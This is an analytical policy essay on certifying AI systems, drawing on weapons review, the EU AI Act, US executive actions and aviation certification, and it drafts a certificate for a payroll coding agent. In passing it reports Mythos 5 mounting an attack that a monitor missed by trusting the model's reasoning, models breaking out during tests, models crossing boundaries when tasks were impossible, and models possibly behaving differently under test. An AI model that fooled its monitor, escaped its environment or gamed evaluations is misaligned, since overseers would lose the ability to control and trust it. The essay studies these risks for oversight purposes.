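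Buchan places the burden on technical experts to show reviewers that a system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they can't, the reviewers may have to limit the system to defence, to stable surroundings or to use under direct human control. For a commercial model, much of the information the experts need belongs to the developer. Even UK AISI, which worked closely with Anthropic and could read the models' full reasoning, lacked the training details it needed to explain Mythos 5's behaviour with confidence. A defence ministry that only buys access to a model may know much less.

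Direct human control also depends on what the person sees. Anthropic's monitor missed most of the Mythos 5 attack because it accepted the model's reasoning. An officer who reads a well-written case for striking a building might make the same mistake, although these experiments did not test people. Showing the officer the underlying evidence before the model's argument would be safer.

Reviewers can make most of the assumptions behind a weapons review hold if a model has a narrow job. Suppose a model reads shipping and airport records and lists the civilian radars in an area, so that a commander can decide whether to launch the radar munition there. Reviewers can state this use, freeze the model and its instructions, and prevent the model from doing anything else. Testers can then give it the records of 299 separate sites where they know the answer, and count the radars it leaves out. The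 model would be unlikely to treat these tests differently from real tasks, because they would look the same. A model that could search networks, choose targets and direct weapons for ten hours at a time would meet none of these conditions, and the evidence from 2026 gives reviewers no basis for approving it.

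## Weapons review as a model or a warning for certifying general-purpose AI

Companies already sell models that can work for ten hours on tasks that nobody listed in advance. Governments have begun to ask for assessments of the most capable models, and AI companies have proposed schemes of their own. None of these schemes copies Article 36, but their designers have to settle similar questions about who tests the system, who decides on the result, what an approval covers and when the system needs another review.

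### The European duties

The European Union has the most detailed rules. Its AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, a campaign group's copy of the provision, defines systemic risk as a risk that arises from the most advanced abilities and could spread widely, harming public health or security, for example. The law presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The provider must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including attempts to make it misbehave. It must also reduce the risks and report serious incidents (activeMind.legal's *Article 55* reproduces the same provision).

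Companies can voluntarily sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to help show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Before putting a model on the market, a signatory identifies the possible systemic risks, tests the model, estimates how likely and how severe each harm is, and decides whether the risks are acceptable. If they are not, the company must hold the model back or add safeguards, then assess it again.

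The Code does not require a model to be predictable. Signatories must run open-ended tests for "unexpected behaviours" and list the foreseeable conditions in which their reasons for release would no longer hold. But they may express a risk in words such as "moderate", and they set their own criteria for acceptable risk.

According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), qualified independent evaluators must also assess the model, unless it is comparable to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find evaluators after reasonable efforts. The company still makes the decision. It must send its report to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, by the time the model goes on sale, or up to 15 business days later if the office believes the company is acting in good faith. The office therefore does not approve models before release.

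### American access before release

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release, Cameron (2026) reports in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*. Taking part is voluntary, and the order gives officials no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

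The White House finished its AI testing framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, notes that it was still unclear in October which models the framework applied to. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the tests cover predictability, or whether a model update leads to new tests.

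Conner nevertheless calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system, because the government has other ways to influence a release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July.

On 29 September, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding.

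### The proposals of November 2026

Anthropic has asked for stricter rules than these. Its June framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would let the government block or deter the release of models with a significant risk of catastrophic harm. Quartz (2026) reports that the framework would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations if their developers earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development.

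Anthropic's chief executive went further on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which lists five principles for American legislation. Stanton (2026) describes them in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) or start using one internally. Government agencies, or third parties they license, would test the models for dangers such as loss of control. Officials could block a release, internal use or even training. Evaluators with roughly the same access as employees would work inside each company, and two further principles would limit the pace of development.

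Such a law would bind Anthropic and its competitors, so Anthropic has a commercial interest in the details. The table compares Amodei's proposals with the existing arrangements.

| | EU Act and Code | US framework | Amodei's proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is predictability required? | No, but testers look for unexpected behaviour | Unknown | Not by name |
| Who tests? | The company, usually with outside evaluators | The government, if the company agrees | Government agencies or licensed third parties |
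| Who decides on release? | The company | The company, in principle | The company, unless the government blocks it |
| What leads to a new assessment? | Material changes, serious incidents, or six months | Unknown, apart from a new release | A new training run or internal deployment |

### Reviewing before anyone uses the system

Article 36 applies from the first studies of a weapon, and the American directive requires senior approval before formal development and again before fielding. The European Code ties its full assessment to the sale of a model, with lighter tests during development. This leaves a gap, because a model can do harm before anyone sells it. The break-ins of 2026 all happened during tests, and one of the models responsible was an internal research model.

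An early review is harder for a model than for a missile, which has a specification, because nobody knows at the start of training exactly what the model will be able to do. Reviewers can still examine the developer's plans, as American officials do at the first stage of a weapon's approval. They can ask where the developer will test the model, whether that environment has an internet connection, and which results would stop the project. Such a check might have prevented Anthropic's incidents, which an open connection made possible.

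### Approving a use instead of a model

A weapons review covers a stated use, which is the feature most worth borrowing. The European Code differs because it covers models, not the products other companies build with them. A signatory must describe how it expects people to use the model, but customers may use it for something else unless the signatory adds its own restrictions.

Developers can object that customers pay for generality. A model limited to an approved list of tasks would lose much of its value, and no regulator could keep the list up to date. This is a good reason not to certify models task by task, but a weaker reason not to certify particular deployments. A hospital that buys a model to summarise patient records knows what it will use the model for and controls which tools and data the model can reach, so it can state a context of use even though the developer cannot. The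 developer would report on the model and the hospital would review the intended use, much as a manufacturer supplies test data to the state that reviews its munition.

### Repeating the review

The Code has better rules on repeat assessments than most weapons review procedures. According to the copy in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a company may have to update its report after changes such as further training, new tools, more computing power or new uses. It may also have to do so after serious incidents or near misses, including those involving a similar model, and after advances in testing that cast doubt on the earlier results. If the company changes the model deliberately, it has to finish the new assessment before releasing the changed version. The British test for weapons depends on whether the use has changed, so it would not cover a new tool that served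 the same purpose.

The Code still relies on the word "materially", and a company can misjudge a change, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. The Code also sets a six-month deadline for a signatory's most capable models, which helps because the company has to look again even when nobody has noticed a change. But the company may skip the update if it judges that the model's abilities and tendencies have not changed. It would be safer to repeat a short set of tests at every deadline and use the results to decide whether the model needs a full assessment.

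### A person who signs

Directive 3000.09 lists the officials who must approve an autonomous weapon, so an investigator knows whom to question after an accident. The Code divides responsibility within the company. A company can comply by having a board committee oversee the risks, executives manage them, and a senior executive who does not run research or products monitor the process. This arrangement separates reviewers from builders better than some weapons procedures do. However, the Code's measure on responsibilities does not require any one person to sign off on a release.

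A signature would also fit the law on negligence. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* that a company cannot avoid liability for an AI agent just because nobody could foresee exactly what it would do. They argue that published incidents have made harm from agents' unexpected actions foreseeable, so a responsible director has to limit the agent's authority and be able to revoke it. On this argument, the signer mainly vouches that the limits will hold even when the agent does something unexpected.

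### Undefined standards and secret reviews

Weapons review is a warning about standards that each party can define for itself. "Adequately reliable" could mean different things to different states. Similarly, two companies that follow the Code could get the same test results and make different decisions, because each writes its own criteria. Cofone (2026), in *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting*, observes that companies, rather than regulators, increasingly set the standards for judging their own AI systems.

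Proposals for new laws have the same weakness. Amodei's would let officials block a model that presents "an unacceptable risk to the public", but it puts no figure on that risk. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for specifying the override of state laws in far more detail than the measurement methods, the thresholds and the institutions that would assess models.

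The best argument for a loose standard is that nobody yet knows what the right limit is. Models might meet a limit chosen now in tests but not in use, just as the M85's low dud rate in tests did not hold in Lebanon. This is a fair argument against setting one limit for every model. But the Code already requires companies to define measurable levels of risk, justify them and allow a safety margin. A regulator could also require each company to state in advance which test result would stop a release.

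As with weapons, secrecy is easier to defend for test results than for test criteria. Criminals could exploit the details of an attack that defeats a model's safety filters, but that is no reason for a government to hide what its tests are meant to establish, as the White House has done. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the government should not accept AI outputs entirely on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence".

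The AI Office can see more than outsiders can in most weapons reviews. Companies must give it their reports without redactions, apart from any that national security law requires. For each relevant test, the report includes at least five random samples of what the model received and produced, and the office can ask for more. It will often need more, because if a model fails in 1 per cent of runs, five random samples have about a 95 per cent chance of containing no failure.

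### When someone skips the review

Few of the states bound by Article 36 have a known review procedure, and the Protocol sets no specific penalty for the others. AI oversight should be easier to keep consistent, because few companies build the most capable models. The chairs who led drafting of the Code's safety chapter expected its duties to apply to about 5 to 15 companies. They also warned that the computing threshold might soon cover hundreds of models, and they wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff. If the number of models grows faster than the staff, some companies will receive much closer scrutiny than others.

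Another problem with voluntary schemes is that the companies that take the fewest precautions have the most reason to stay out. Amodei wants compulsory rules partly because one company that defects could endanger the public even if all the others behave safely.

Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can require it to restrict or withdraw a model. Courts may impose other consequences. Blycha and colleagues report that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the company developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about their safety.

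A certificate could weaken the threat of lawsuits if companies could use it as a defence. Amodei writes that compliance with AI legislation should not protect a company from liability, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and supports this view in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. This safeguard is important because a certificate that gave companies such protection would encourage them to look for the most lenient assessor.

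### Whether a weak review is worse than none

Critics could argue that a poor review does more harm than no review. An official certificate might make people less careful with AI agents, as a low advertised dud rate reportedly did with the M85. On this view, regulators should rely on firm limits, such as denying agents internet access, until the tests improve.

Supporters of review can reply that people will form expectations anyway, from advertising or from an agent's first successes. A review requires someone to write down what the testers did not try. It can also lead to the limits critics want, because weapons reviewers mostly attach conditions and seldom refuse a weapon outright.

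The reply is convincing only if users see more than the verdict. British commanders relied on a single percentage for the M85. A certificate is harder to misread if it gives the test conditions next to each figure and leaves a line blank where there is no evidence.

### A certificate for a coding agent

Suppose a company wants an AI agent to fix faults in its payroll software. When staff report a fault, the agent finds the cause, changes the code and checks that the program still runs.

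Testers choose 600 of the past year's fault reports at random and give them to the agent in the environment where it would work. Programmers who know how the company eventually corrected each fault judge the results. The agent gets 48 corrections wrong. It never tries to leave its environment or use a password that nobody gave it. A reviewer could then draft this certificate:

| Line | Entry | Can the reviewer fill it in? |
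|---|---|---|
| System | Model version, instructions, tools, memory and computing limit | Yes, if the developer reports every change |
| Permitted tasks | Correct reported faults in the payroll software | Yes |
| Environment | Separate copy of the code, with no internet, real salary data or live passwords | Yes |
| Wrong corrections | 48 of 600, so below about 10% at 95% confidence | Yes |
| Attempts to leave the environment | 0 of 600, so below 0.5% at 95% confidence | Partly |
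| Rate of rare, severe harm | Blank | No |
| Behaviour in other tasks or environments | Blank | No |
| Conditions | A programmer checks every change before use; the company keeps logs; any team member can stop the agent | Yes |
| Expiry | Six months, or sooner after a change to the system or a serious incident | Yes, but the period is a judgement |
| Signed by | A named executive outside the software team | Yes |

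The figure for wrong corrections is fairly reliable, because the test cases come from the same source as the agent's future work and the programmers know the right answers. It would become unreliable if the company rewrote the software. The programmers may also overlook some mistakes, so a second person should check a sample of their judgements.

The figure for attempts to leave the environment is less reliable. Ordinary fault reports give the agent little reason to suspect a test, but they may not give it much reason to break out either. Some models that behaved well elsewhere crossed boundaries when they had no permitted way to finish a task. The testers should therefore add a batch of impossible tasks and report the result separately.

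Even after 600 clean runs, the agent's true failure rate could still be 0.5 per cent. If staff give the agent 1,000 faults a month, that rate would mean about five attempts a month to leave the environment. The company therefore needs separate evidence that the environment would contain the agent, for example from specialists who try to break out of it.

The testers have to leave the line for rare, severe harm blank. To show that such harm occurs in fewer than one task in a million, they would need about three million runs without it, which at 20 minutes each is a million hours of an agent's time. The company could run many copies at once, but it does not have three million independent fault reports to test them on.

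Nobody tested the agent on other tasks, so that line is blank as well. If a manager asks the agent to answer employees' questions about their pay, the certificate no longer applies.

The "system" line is most likely to become wrong without anyone noticing. The company probably reaches the model through the developer's servers, where the developer may change a filter or replace the model. The certificate would then describe a system that the company no longer uses, so a contract should fix the version or require advance notice of changes.

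A developer who wanted the same certificate for the model in general would have to write "any lawful task" and "any environment" on it. No sample of tests could represent all those tasks and environments, so the certificate could not include the two measured failure rates and would give a buyer only a version number and a signature.

### Aviation's limits and its outside certifier

Civil aviation has numbers for the kind of rare, severe failure that the coding agent's certificate leaves blank. American and European regulators of large passenger aircraft set stricter limits for failures with worse effects:

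| Effect of the failure | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
|---|---|
| Major, such as a significant increase in the crew's workload | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous, such as serious injury to a few people on board | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic, usually the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

The aircraft manufacturer does much of the testing and analysis, but airlines cannot fly passengers in a new design until a public authority has certified it. Major modifications need approval too. Aviation certification thus avoids two weaknesses of weapons review, which has no defined standard and lets states judge their own purchases.

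Engineers establish a probability of one in a billion by combining the failure rates of parts, rather than by flying for billions of hours. If two devices each fail independently once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. This method works for parts with a long service record, but not for two copies of a language model, whose failures would not be independent.

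For aircraft software, too, regulators rely on the development process rather than a measured failure rate. Engineers must link tests to written requirements, and the process becomes more demanding as the possible harm increases. A language model learns its behaviour from data, so its parts have no comparable list of requirements.

The Institute for Security and Technology describes Anthropic's June framework as a testing regime in the style of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator. The comparison fits outside certification better than it fits numerical standards. The FAA's record also shows how a certifier can become dependent on the company it oversees. The agency had delegated much of the 737 MAX's safety assessment to Boeing before two crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Boeing had rated the unintended activation of a new flight-control function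 as less than catastrophic, partly because it assumed that pilots would react quickly. An AI regulator with too few experts could also come to rely too heavily on the companies it oversees.

Grading failures by severity is still useful for the coding agent. The company may tolerate wrong corrections in 8 per cent of tasks if a programmer catches most of them, and it can measure that rate directly. It should tolerate almost no risk to real salary data, and because it cannot measure a risk that small, it has to rely on barriers that keep the agent away from the data.

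### Arguing that a use is safe

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. British regulators, for example, require operators of offshore oil platforms to make this argument, then look for weaknesses in it. The claims-based approach that Jin and Kapusta propose for military AI has a similar structure. The European Code also requires something close to a safety case, since a company must justify a release and list the conditions that would undermine the justification.

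The main claim for the coding agent might be that it is very unlikely to cause a wrong salary payment. One supporting claim is that the agent cannot reach the live payroll system. The evidence for this would come from an inspection and from attempts to break out. Another supporting claim is that programmers will catch most wrong corrections, which testers could check by planting errors in the agent's work and counting how many the programmers find.

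Suppose they find 90 per cent. If 8 per cent of the agent's corrections are wrong, and real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, about eight wrong corrections in every 1,000 tasks would reach the live software. The company can then decide whether to accept that rate or add another check, such as comparing each month's payments with the last. Provided the barriers hold, it can decide this without knowing how often the agent would do something rare and severe.

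A safety case can also make the people who write it overconfident. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An official inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that many people had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and that this assumption had undermined the aircraft's safety case. An AI company could similarly assume that a new model is safe because the previous one caused little harm.

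Someone with no stake in the release should therefore try to refute the argument, and needs enough access to the model to do so. Outside evaluators often have limited access. Amodei's embedded evaluators would have much more, and Anthropic has already begun working with some voluntarily. But a company can end a voluntary arrangement, so regulators could rely on this check only if the law required it.
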